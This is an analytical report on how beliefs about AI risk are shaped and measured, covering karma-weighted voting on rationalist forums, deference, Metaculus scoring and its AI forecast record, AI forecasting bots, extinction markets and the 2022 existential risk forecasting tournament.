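One reply showed how such a loop could run away. If 67 members of one faction and 33 of another vote only for their own side, the majority's comments score about twice as high when all votes are equal. If voting power rose in proportion to karma, the majority's members would soon have twice the votes each, so their comments would score four times as high, then eight times, and so on. The actual scale prevents this. If the majority's members have 5,000 karma each and the minority's have 2,500, their strong votes are worth 8 and 7 points, and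 the majority's comments score 2.3 times as high, compared with 2.0 under equal votes. In large votes, the size of the faction therefore matters much more than the weighting. Weighting is a greater danger for comments with few voters, as in the first example, where two people can outweigh six.

Very few people hold the strongest votes. *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum* names the highest-karma EA Forum users, four with over 10,000 karma and eight with between 6,000 and 9,000. At the current vote weights, those 12 people could together move a score by 100 points, as much as 100 newcomers casting one-point votes. *Revisiting the karma system* criticises such concentrated power because it lets a small group influence which threads people see.

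The same critic notes that scores inflate as members accumulate karma. If 40 members with just under 1,000 karma each give a post an ordinary vote, it gets 40 points. Once they have all passed 1,000, the same 40 votes are worth 80 points. Anyone who compares the scores of top AI posts from different years would then mistake this inflation for growing enthusiasm.

Critics also doubt that karma measures the right thing. A member who earned it by writing about animal welfare has the same voting power on posts about AI. A machine-learning professor who joins to comment on one post has an ordinary vote worth one point, and may never have time to earn more. Two of the EA Forum's staff have argued that karma overrates some kinds of post, particularly those about the community. They considered renaming the "Top" sorting to make clearer what karma measures.

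Defenders reply that karma is an imperfect but useful sign of judgement, because people earn it by writing things that other members found worth reading. They also say that weighting keeps moderation manageable. When a post attracts a sudden crowd from elsewhere, regular members can still decide what the forum promotes, whereas the top posts on Reddit are often those that reached a mass audience. Fake accounts gain little, since a strong vote from a new account is worth one point. Weighting is a weaker defence against established members who act together. EA Forum moderators have occasionally found people asking their colleagues to vote for an organisation's posts, which the rules forbid. Ten colleagues with 1,000 karma each could add 60 points with strong votes.

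Defenders of the forums mostly rely on their own observations when they argue that dissent survives. One moderator said that most posts with negative scores deserved them, and that strong votes rarely suppressed good posts. Others said they regularly saw controversial ideas change people's minds on the forum. One pointed out that the members with the most karma disagree with one another. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, is one of these members and severely criticises both the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum, and Open Philanthropy, long effective altruism's largest funder.

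These impressions come from people who still use the forum. One respondent to the poll, who had largely left, warned that this would bias the result towards the existing system. This person had argued against claims that races differ genetically in intelligence, and said that opponents responded by downvoting older, unrelated posts, which reduced the respondent's voting power. Forum rules ban mass downvoting, but administrators don't normally look at who voted for what unless they suspect a violation. One person's account can't show how common such departures are, and neither can a poll of current users, since it misses everyone who has left.

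Several people wanted to keep weighted votes but limit their effect. One suggested counting at most a third of the votes on each side as strong, and hiding a comment only if more people voted against it than for it. In the first example, one of the two strong votes would then count as an ordinary vote, and the total would rise from −12 to −6. The comment would stay visible because only four of the ten voters opposed it. The forums' operators could recalculate old rankings with every vote counted once. If the top posts about AI stayed nearly the same, the dispute would matter little to outsiders who read them.

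### Borrowed estimates

Voting makes some members' judgements count for more. Members can also give influence to someone they trust by adopting that person's estimate. Many people in effective altruism distinguish between their "independent impression", based on the arguments and evidence they have assessed themselves, and their "all-things-considered view", which also takes account of what others think. Someone might have an independent impression of 5% but put the risk at 20% because people who have studied it longer are more worried.

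Deference can make a group's average depend heavily on one member. Suppose one respected writer's independent impression is that the risk is 50%, while nine other members' impressions are 10%. The average is 14%. If the nine each move halfway towards the writer, they report 30% and the average rises to 32%. A survey would show ten people who mostly agree that the risk is fairly high, but the writer's impression would have 55% of the weight in that average. If that impression fell to 20% and the others again moved halfway towards it from their own, the average would drop to 15.5%, even though the others had learned nothing new.

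The ten reported views contain about as much information as three equally good independent judgements. Adding more followers hardly helps. If each moves halfway towards the view they follow, even a million of them can't raise the figure above four. The problem gets worse if people mistake the reported views for independent ones. A newcomer who sees ten estimates of around 30% may think that ten people have examined the question, defer to all of them, and add another dependent estimate.

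The nine may be right to defer if the writer is much better informed, but they should say that they have done so. A survey could ask people for their independent impressions, their all-things-considered views, and the names of those who influenced them most. The gap between the average impression and the average all-things-considered view would show how much people defer, and the names would show how many sources they rely on. The surveys of safety professionals asked for a single probability, so a reader can't tell from the medians whether fifty people worked through the arguments or five did and the other forty-five trusted them.

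Even honest independent impressions may not be very independent of one another, because forum members may have learned to reason from the same essays. LessWrong's guide says that members expect one another to know concepts from Yudkowsky's Sequences, much as people at a mathematics conference expect one another to know calculus. The original series had about 700 posts, and the guide recommends starting with a selection of 50. These essays are mainly about reasoning rather than the probability of extinction, so their readers share a sense of which arguments are strong, not a ready-made estimate.

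### An outside account of the community

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), published in *First Monday*, is a qualitative study of how shared beliefs about AI risk spread. It argues that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into a single "AI safety epistemic community", with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. It describes four places where the community produces and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research papers, and prize competitions.

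They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who wants to do good. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows online debates about AI and takes a job building language models at a technology company. In the evenings, the student reads safety papers that others have posted to the same forums. The four mechanisms can reinforce one another along such a path. A forecast may become the premise of a paper, a prize may pay people to extend the paper's argument, and the next student may find all of it recommended on a forum. In 2022, a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up by supporting many of the community's projects, until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

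The account shows how an outsider could meet the same belief in a forum post, a forecast and a paper and mistake it for three independent judgements. It doesn't establish how often that happens, because a description of institutions can't show how many members' estimates depend on them. The study also deliberately leaves out parallel groups, such as researchers in "AI ethics" who concentrate on present harms. Most academic fields have career advice, prizes and journals that cite one another, so without a comparison it is hard to tell whether AI safety is unusually closed. Guests at the 2026 summit of the community's leaders disagreed widely about the size of the risk, so the community is less uniform than a single label suggests. Learning a belief from a community also doesn't make it false. Medical students, for example, learn much of what they know from their teachers.

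When a member shared the paper on LessWrong, the replies were mostly about presentation. One reader found the introduction hard to read and couldn't identify the main finding, while another discussed how to format abstracts. Nobody in that exchange addressed whether the four mechanisms exist or how strong they are.

Outside checks are the usual protection against a closed circle of this kind, and they seem to be rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers for any mention of an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break the central claim, and found none. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that mention one could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations or remaining risks.

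Navaie coded all ten papers alone and describes the exercise as a pilot for a larger study with a second coder. The sample includes work on training methods and robustness by researchers who may never have used these forums, and the pilot has no comparable figure for other AI research. Still, it suggests that readers often have to judge a safety claim without an independent test, which is likely to give an author's reputation more weight.

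### Criticism that members rewarded

The best evidence against groupthink on LessWrong is that members have upvoted criticism of the ideas and organisation of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives two examples. Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, a long critique of the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded and that is now called MIRI, was for years the most upvoted post on the site. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed many of Yudkowsky's arguments, was also well received.

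However, both critics were already well known in these circles, and Christiano shares Yudkowsky's view that AI could be catastrophic. The examples show that members reward disagreement about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it, but they are weaker evidence of how members treat a stranger who thinks the whole concern is mistaken. A moderator also chose the examples to answer the charge of groupthink, so they are not a random sample of criticism.

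The same moderator says that in ordinary voting, good posts do well whether or not they agree with the consensus, while poor posts usually gain a few points if they agree with it and lose a few if they disagree. The moderator considers the downvotes deserved, since most complaints come from people who argue badly or repeat old points without answering the standard replies. But the bias affects poor posts, which are the kind most newcomers write.

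Suppose 100 worried and 100 sceptical newcomers join, and 70 in each group lose points for poor first comments. If half of those 70 sceptics give up and nobody else does, 65 sceptics remain alongside 100 worried members. Even if every good sceptical post still had a high score, a survey would then find that sceptics made up 39% of the new members, down from half of those who joined.

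## Track records of open forecasting platforms

Outsiders can check the judgement of a forecasting platform's members against events, which they cannot do with a forum. They also need to know what the platform's rules reward, because a forecast is good evidence of what members believe only if they gain by reporting their beliefs honestly.

### How Metaculus builds its forecast

Metaculus users answer yes-or-no questions with a probability. Each forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it, or until the question closes. The site's Community Prediction is the median of the standing forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. By default, it excludes automated forecasters (bots).

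Suppose six people forecast 10% last year and four forecast 30% this week. The ordinary median is 10%. If each recent forecast counted double, the four recent ones would have 8 of the 14 total weight, and the median would be 30%. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily lets the published figure respond to news even if most past forecasters never return. It also lets a few recent forecasters move the figure, whether they have new evidence or have only read one another's comments.

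When a question opens, Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while so that the first few forecasts don't anchor the rest. After that, users can see it unless they turn it off in their settings. Blind forecasting improved the average on Estimize, but on Metaculus only the forecasts from the hidden period are blind in that way. The questions about AGI and extinction stay open for decades, so almost everyone who forecasts on them today could see the Community Prediction first.

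### What the scores and prizes reward

Metaculus computes its scores from the logarithm of the probability that a user gave to the actual outcome. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is

score = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is that probability. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and near-certainty in the right answer scores almost 100. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely and says so gets +68 if it happens and −132 if it doesn't, an average of +28. Exaggerating to 90% would bring +85 or −232, an average of only +21. The Peer score is 100 times the gap between a user's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question, so choosing easy questions brings no advantage. Both scores average over the whole time a question is open, which rewards people for forecasting early and updating.

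As with the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe, but copying the crowd's forecast is a good policy for someone who wants to save effort. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8 and has ranked in the top 10 of the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A user who re-entered the Community Prediction could expect to do better than most people who make their own forecasts. One of the site's leaderboards adds up Baseline scores over all questions, so it also favours people who forecast on many questions, which leaves them less time for each.

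Copying the median leaves it unchanged but makes it harder for later forecasts to shift. If 11 of 21 users have copied a figure of 10% and the other ten all raise their forecasts to 40%, the median stays at 10%. Metaculus' main defence is to hide the median at first. Some tournaments count forecasts from this hidden period for half or all of a user's coverage, which is the share of a question's lifetime for which the user had a forecast standing. Metaculus says this closed the loophole, which is true for those tournaments but not for long-running questions whose medians have been visible for years.

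Medals and prizes encourage forecasters to exaggerate because, as the theory of forecasting contests predicts, a prize for rank rewards people for standing apart from the crowd. According to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, gold medals go to the top 1% of users, silver to the next 1% and bronze to the following 3%. Metaculus limits the role of luck by treating anyone with less than 30 questions' worth of coverage as if they had 30. It also gives medals for comments based on other users' upvotes, so users are rewarded for approval too.

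Metaculus awards tournament prize money in proportion to the square of a user's total Peer score, and a negative total earns nothing. It acknowledges that users with totals near zero can gain slightly by exaggerating. For example, an honest forecast on the last question might add or subtract 10 points with equal probability, while an exaggerated one might add 30 or subtract 32. If negative totals count as zero, a user starting from zero would have an average squared total of 50 with the honest forecast and 450 with the exaggerated one. For a user who already has 1,000 points, the honest forecast gives an average about 0.1% higher.

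The formula that Metaculus used until March 2024 gave a stronger reason to gamble. It raised e to the power of a user's total score relative to the crowd's median. If both the user and the crowd think an event is 80% likely, an honest forecast leaves the user's payoff unchanged. Forecasting 99% instead multiplies the payoff by 1.36 if the event happens and nearly wipes it out if it doesn't, for an average gain of 9%. Over ten such questions, the average payoff would be about 2.4 times as large, although all ten events would happen only 11% of the time.

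Herding is therefore likely to be a larger problem than exaggeration on the long-running AI questions, where forecasters can see the median and no prize is at stake. The reverse is likely in tournaments, especially older ones.

### The record on AI questions

In 2023 Metaculus staff scored the site's resolved AI questions. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.207 and the Metaculus Prediction had 0.182. A critic had called the crowd's performance close to chance, based on a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus replied that guessing 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who always said 71% and was right 71% of the time would score about 0.207. The crowd did much better on all questions that resolved in 2021, scoring 0.108, though AI questions may be harder.

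The staff also simulated a crowd whose probabilities were exactly right. This simulated crowd scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time, so the result is compatible with perfect calibration. But with only 64 questions, it is also compatible with a crowd that was noticeably miscalibrated.

Always guessing 50% is also too weak a baseline. About 70% of the questions in the site's main feed resolve as No. If the AI questions resolved as No at the same rate, a forecaster who always answered 30% would score 0.21, almost the same as the crowd.

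In an earlier check, an outside volunteer collected all 259 AI questions then on the site and took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life, before the answer became obvious. On 41 yes-or-no questions about whether some development would happen by a deadline, the crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would happen, and 11 did. The crowd's Brier score was 0.203, slightly worse than the 0.197 it would have scored by always answering 30%. If the crowd's probabilities had been right and the questions independent, 11 or fewer developments would have happened only about 2.5% of the time. But AI progress tends to speed up or slow down on many fronts at once, so the evidence is weaker than that percentage suggests.

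Corrected for selection, the date questions weakly suggest that the crowd expected too many events too soon. Of the 41 questions that asked when something would happen, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the crowd's median date. This seemed to show that the crowd expected events too late, but events that come late haven't resolved yet, so an early check will find mostly early events even if the crowd's dates are accurate. The volunteer therefore looked at all 41. For 11 of them, the crowd had given at least a 25% chance that the event would have happened by the time of the check, and its probabilities implied that about seven of the 11 would have happened. Four had, or perhaps five, since one question seemed overdue for resolution. Of the other 30, which the crowd had rated below 25%, three had happened.

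The crowd's clearest fault was overconfidence about quantities. Sixteen resolved questions required a numerical forecast related to the speed or safety of AI progress. Eight resolved on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other, so the crowd did not lean either way. Only two answers fell inside the forecast ranges that should have contained half of them. If the questions were independent, a result this poor would happen by chance about once in 500 times. Some misses had causes outside AI research, such as bitcoin miners driving up the price of graphics chips.

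Metaculus' 2023 analysis was more favourable to the crowd on 88 questions with numerical or date answers. Its score was equivalent to averaging the Brier score over every possible question of the form "will the answer be below x?". The crowd scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the permitted range. That is another weak baseline, because question writers usually include values that nobody expects.

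Forecasters have underestimated AI progress on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters on another platform, Hypermind, to predict the best scores that AI would reach in later years. For June 2022 they expected 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the best model reached 50.3%. Steinhardt then compared several groups' forecasts for June 2023. The Metaculus crowd did best, slightly ahead of Steinhardt, and the paid Hypermind forecasters did worst. This favours an open platform over a paid panel, but the comparison covers only two benchmarks in one year, and the same few language models set the scores on both.

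All of these questions closed before the recent surge in AI capabilities, and there is little newer evidence. Spiro compiled 568 yes-or-no questions on all subjects that resolved between 2019 and 2025, on which the crowd's Brier score was 0.084. In a subset sorted by topic, the crowd's average probability on technology questions was 25 percentage points above the share of events that happened for questions resolved before November 2022, and 8 points below it for later ones. The crowd may have learned to expect less or begun to underestimate technology, but the comparison includes only 16 early questions and eight later ones.

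### How the AGI date has moved

The Metaculus AI forecasts that get the most attention are for two versions of AGI, a weak one and a harder one that also includes a robotics test. Neither question had resolved by mid-2026.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI (median) | General AI (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | – |
| 2023 | January 2026 | – |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
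| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| Mid-2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* describes the 2023 forecast as about 25 years earlier than the one from early 2020. Since then, the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved about 20 months later. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the crowd gave a 25% chance of arrival by September 2025. The question had not resolved by then or by January 2026. One missed median is weak evidence against a crowd, because even a well-calibrated crowd should see half of all events come after their median date.

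The estimate's long move towards earlier dates between 2020 and 2023 is more informative. Forecasters who can tell that their estimate will keep moving earlier should move it now, so a good estimate shouldn't drift steadily in one direction. A crowd that anchors on its own displayed median would drift, because each visitor would move only part of the way towards what the latest evidence implies. But a run of surprising news would produce the same pattern, and there was plenty of it in the early 2020s.

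Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys and models based on computing power have also moved towards earlier dates, and they regard this agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. However, the methods are not fully independent, because researchers and Metaculus users react to the same model releases and may read each other's forecasts.

By mid-2026, about 1,900 Metaculus users had forecast when AGI would arrive, but only 168 had forecast whether humans would be extinct five years after it. Their median probability of extinction was 1%. Only 41 had forecast the size of the human population at that point. The platform's forecasts of AI risk therefore come from a much smaller and more self-selected group than its forecasts of AGI's arrival.

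### A tenfold disagreement between forecasters

In 2022 Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong track records, gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. The Metaculus estimate of AI risk at the time was about 2–2.5%, but Metaculus derived it from questions about a collapse in the human population, so it excluded takeovers that left most people alive. Even so, both numbers could be right only if about one takeover in ten, at most, ended in near-extinction. Few people who expect a takeover think near-extinction would be that unlikely to follow, so the difference in definitions probably explains only part of the gap.

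One of Samotsvety's members argued that the Metaculus number deserved little weight because the site's incentives favoured shallow forecasts on many questions and anyone could open an account. The member guessed that fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done the equivalent of reading one long report on the subject. Another forecaster noted that this member's own record was about as good as the whole crowd's. That is a good reason to prefer Samotsvety on questions that resolve soon, but it is less useful on extinction, where people who chose to work together may share a mistake that their track records have never tested.

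The scoring rule may also have lowered the Metaculus number. If humanity survives, a user who believes the risk of extinction is 5% and says so will score +93, while one who enters 0.1%, the lowest value the site allows, will score almost +100. If humanity doesn't survive, there will be no scores. Users have joked about this incentive for years. The reward is only seven points and may be decades away, so the scoring rule probably matters less than the difference in who was forecasting.

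### AI tools as a shared influence

People who never read the same forum may still consult the same AI systems. To test whether this matters, Spiro gave the 568 questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, even though competing companies built them. By the usual formula for the effective number of judgements, the three models count as about 1.2 independent ones. Each model also overestimated how often the events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

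Spiro then tested whether the models had influenced the human crowd, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For each question, Spiro compared the last Community Prediction before November 2022 with the first one after January 2023. The crowd had moved slightly towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the actual outcomes. After adjusting for the shift towards outcomes, the remaining movement was about 2% of the distance to the models' answers and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

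This is weak reassurance, because the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and its margin of error allows a shift of up to 7%. The study period also ended within about three months of ChatGPT's release, when few people regularly asked chatbots for probabilities. It therefore provides very little evidence about forecasters in 2026, who have much better models to consult.

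People have good reason to copy AI models' forecasts, because the best bots, as a team, now forecast about as well as professionals. Metaculus's regular FutureEval tournament compares bots with ten professional forecasters chosen for their track records. On a yes-or-no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave the correct answer. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26, which is indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, compared with nine in the spring.

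The professionals had some advantages. In the spring round they had three days for each question and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' answers. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that bots have also done well against a wider field, holding five of the top ten places in August 2026 in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament open to people and machines. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these bots, but the leaderboard is public.

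A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored about −12 against the professionals, while the ten best nearly tied with them. Metaculus had chosen those ten by their results on other questions, so luck in this comparison didn't affect the choice. On questions that resolve within months, selecting forecasters by track record improves accuracy more than recruiting more of them.

Accurate AI tools could still make a crowd's forecasts worse. If a hundred forecasters all consult the same model and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.5, they are worth about two independent forecasters instead of five, although each may be more accurate than before. Crowds can also influence AI forecasts. *ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, shows entrants the market price on some questions. *The Copier Line* reports that 442 of 527 forecasters on the test scored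 worse than that price and that none demonstrably beat it. Many AI forecasters would do better by repeating the crowd's number, so a person who asks one for a second opinion may get the crowd's opinion back.

### Who builds the bots

Bot makers are another self-selected group, and they choose each bot's model, sources and instructions. In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 makers who had won prizes in recent forecasting tournaments for bots. All 15 were men, aged between 20 and 60, and most lived in the United States and worked in software. The interviewees volunteered, so they may not be typical of prize winners. If a tenth of all winners were women, a random sample of 15 would be all men about a fifth of the time.

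The technology the builders share probably matters more for their forecasts. The organisers supply a default template that tells the bot to act as a professional forecaster, gathers news through one search service and combines several runs into a single forecast. Builders can change any of this, and many of the successful ones did. But in the spring 2026 tournament, all ten of the highest-placed builders who answered Metaculus' survey used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 in their final forecasts. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots, so entry is open to people without a company behind them. Open entry brings in new people but not necessarily new sources of error, since a student and a start-up may both rely on the same model.

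### Markets on extinction

Prediction markets offer money instead of points, which should discourage careless forecasts, but nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out. The problem is milder for catastrophes that some people would survive, and its size depends on what money would be worth afterwards.

Suppose a trader thinks a catastrophe has probability p, and that a dollar after the catastrophe would be worth only v times as much as a dollar in normal times. A "yes" share is then worth p × v to the trader and a "no" share is worth 1 − p. One share of each always pays a dollar in total, so the price at which the trader is indifferent between them is

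price of "yes" = (p × v) / (p × v + 1 − p)

Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. If money would keep its value after the event, a contract that pays out if it happens is worth 10% of its payout to the trader. If money would lose half its value, the contract is worth 5.3%. Money would have no value after extinction, so a contract on extinction is worth zero, however likely the trader thinks extinction is.

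In practice, the price of a "yes" share on extinction doesn't fall to zero, because betting against extinction ties up money. At 4% interest, a dollar payable at the end of 2100 is worth about 5.5 cents today, so no sensible trader would pay 90 cents for a "no" share that pays out then. Even in a one-year market, a "no" share at 98 cents returns only about 2%, less than the interest, so a "yes" price of 2% can persist when every trader thinks the risk is zero. Some markets pay interest on stakes, which removes this effect and leaves the price near zero, because nobody could collect on a "yes" share after extinction.

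Play money doesn't solve the incentive problem in markets on extinction. A reader commenting on *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* (2026) recalled traders describing bets against extinction as "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". The post proposes putting $1 million into each of 100 Polymarket questions about the future of AI. Markets on smaller events, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage, can pay their winners, and their prices would be informative. Someone would still have to judge how much evidence such an attack provides about the risk of extinction.

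Two people who disagree about extinction can bet on it if the sceptic pays first. For example, the sceptic gives the worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays $200 at the end of 2040 if humanity is still here. At 4% interest, the $200 is worth about $115 today, so the worried person should accept only if they put the chance of extinction before then above about 13%. The sceptic should accept only if they put it below that and trust the worried person to save enough to repay.

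## Invited forecasting tournaments

Anyone can join an open platform, so some researchers recruit their forecasters instead. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest project of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biological threats, nuclear weapons, climate change and long-run risk in general. They worked through 172 questions, some about the next two years and others about 2100.

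Most of the superforecasters had earned the title by finishing near the top of forecasting tournaments that a research agency of the US intelligence services ran in the early 2010s. The rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters stay accurate for several years. Their record of accuracy is on geopolitical questions, mostly with horizons of two years or less.

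### How the 2022 tournament worked

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other. In the fourth, each team read another team's arguments before making its final forecasts. The first stage is valuable because it recorded what people thought before they saw anyone else's forecast, which almost no extinction forecast on Metaculus does.

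Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions that events would settle. For the other questions, the institute also asked them to predict one another's forecasts, and it offered bonuses to people who predicted these well and wrote persuasive reasons.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had argued a few months earlier that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, partly because it is hard to find short-run questions that are good proxies for long-run outcomes. Scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters avoids waiting for events. In the simplest version, called reciprocal scoring, two teams work on the same question without contact, and each earns more the closer its forecast is to the other's median. If the evidence points to a 2% risk, a team that expects the other to be careful should expect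 the other's median to be about 2%, so it does best by working out that figure and reporting it.

Rewarding each team for matching the other's median forecast depends on each expecting the other to follow the evidence. If both know that surveys of AI researchers keep producing a median of 5%, each may expect the other to say 5%, and then 5% is the most profitable answer whatever the evidence suggests. The method can also discourage people from using private knowledge. An engineer who has seen something alarming that the other team hasn't gains nothing by raising the forecast, since the other team's median won't reflect it. Paying for persuasive reasons partly fixes this, because the engineer can earn money by sharing the knowledge.

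The participants who best predicted others' estimates gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. In the discussion of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one contributor suggested that people with this skill may also forecast more accurately. They may, but the result could also arise without any difference in judgement, because people tend to assume that others think as they do. If all 169 participants had guessed that the median matched their own estimate, those near the median would have predicted it better than those who said 20%. Since the typical estimate was low, the best predictors would have been people with low estimates.

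### Eight times apart

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction was defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. For all causes together, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of extinction and a 9% chance of catastrophe, while the median expert gave 6% and 20%.

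The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI when the gap is measured in percentage points, but the ratio between their extinction estimates was about as large for nuclear war. Experts on nuclear war put the chance that it would wipe out humanity by 2100 at 0.55%, against 0.074% for the superforecasters. That is a sevenfold gap, compared with an eightfold gap for AI, although the nuclear experts and the AI experts were different people. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the dispute about AI may be a more general one about how to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. People may also take up a subject because they already think it dangerous, which would inflate the experts' estimates in every field.

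The published 95% confidence intervals around these medians show where the median of similar forecasters would probably fall, not how uncertain each forecaster was. For extinction from all causes, the top of the superforecasters' interval was only twice the bottom. Many forecasters round to the same few numbers, which narrows the interval further.

Four months of argument changed few minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants have since blamed the format. One had good conversations about the subject elsewhere but doubted that comment threads were suited to such a complicated argument, and wanted to set up calls. Another needed about 90 minutes for a single initial forecast on pandemics and had forgotten the details by the time feedback came, often more than a week later. The same participant's team was "a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames". A third wondered whether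 strong team identities had made people stubborn. These accounts make the failure to converge weaker evidence that argument can't resolve the disagreement. They don't explain Karger and colleagues' finding that the most worried participants overestimated other people's forecasts.

### How the experts came to be there

The invited experts were still self-selected. The institute contacted organisations working on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, but it also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts then screened them for publications and work history, with a third settling disagreements, and offered places to those with the most expertise. The 80 experts, including 32 on AI, were therefore mostly people who had wanted to spend months discussing existential risk and whom the organisers judged well qualified.

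About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In the previous year, 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours working on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. Attending one meetup is a loose tie, and it may result from an interest in these risks rather than cause it. But the share of experts who had attended is large enough to affect the median. In the most extreme case, if they all gave higher estimates than every other expert, the published median would be at the 86th percentile of the other experts' estimates. With a share of 9%, the same assumption would move the median only to the 55th percentile. The real distortion must be smaller, and the institute's meetup figures cover all the experts, not the AI experts separately.

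Participants also self-selected by dropping out. About 19% of the superforecasters did so, compared with 51% of the experts. If those rates apply to the full groups, about 72 superforecasters and 39 experts remained. This would have raised the superforecasters' share from 53% to 65% and lowered the median forecast of the remaining participants, even if nobody had changed their mind.

One reader of the results suggested that experts who join such an unusual tournament are likely to score high on the personality trait of openness, which may make them more willing to accept arguments about extinction. The reader proposed testing participants' personalities and recruiting a third group, such as academics with no connection to existential risk, who would commit as much time. Members of the public who answered an ordinary poll wouldn't be a suitable comparison, since a poll takes ten minutes. Nobody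 has reported running the proposed test.

The superforecasters were also selected, for accuracy on questions where dramatic outcomes are rare. Forecasting such questions may teach people to distrust predictions of sudden change, which would make them more accurate in most years but less accurate in a period of very fast technical progress.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how the two groups did. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students.

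| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Experts gave each of the four results between two and four times as much probability as superforecasters did. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone. They favour the experts by a ratio of roughly two to four, rather than the 65 or so that multiplying the ratios would give if the results were unrelated. This doesn't settle which group is the better judge of AI.

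On the climate questions, the superforecasters were more accurate than the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. Superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their greater accuracy on AI may reflect a general expectation of rapid change as well as knowledge of the field.

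Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Both were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

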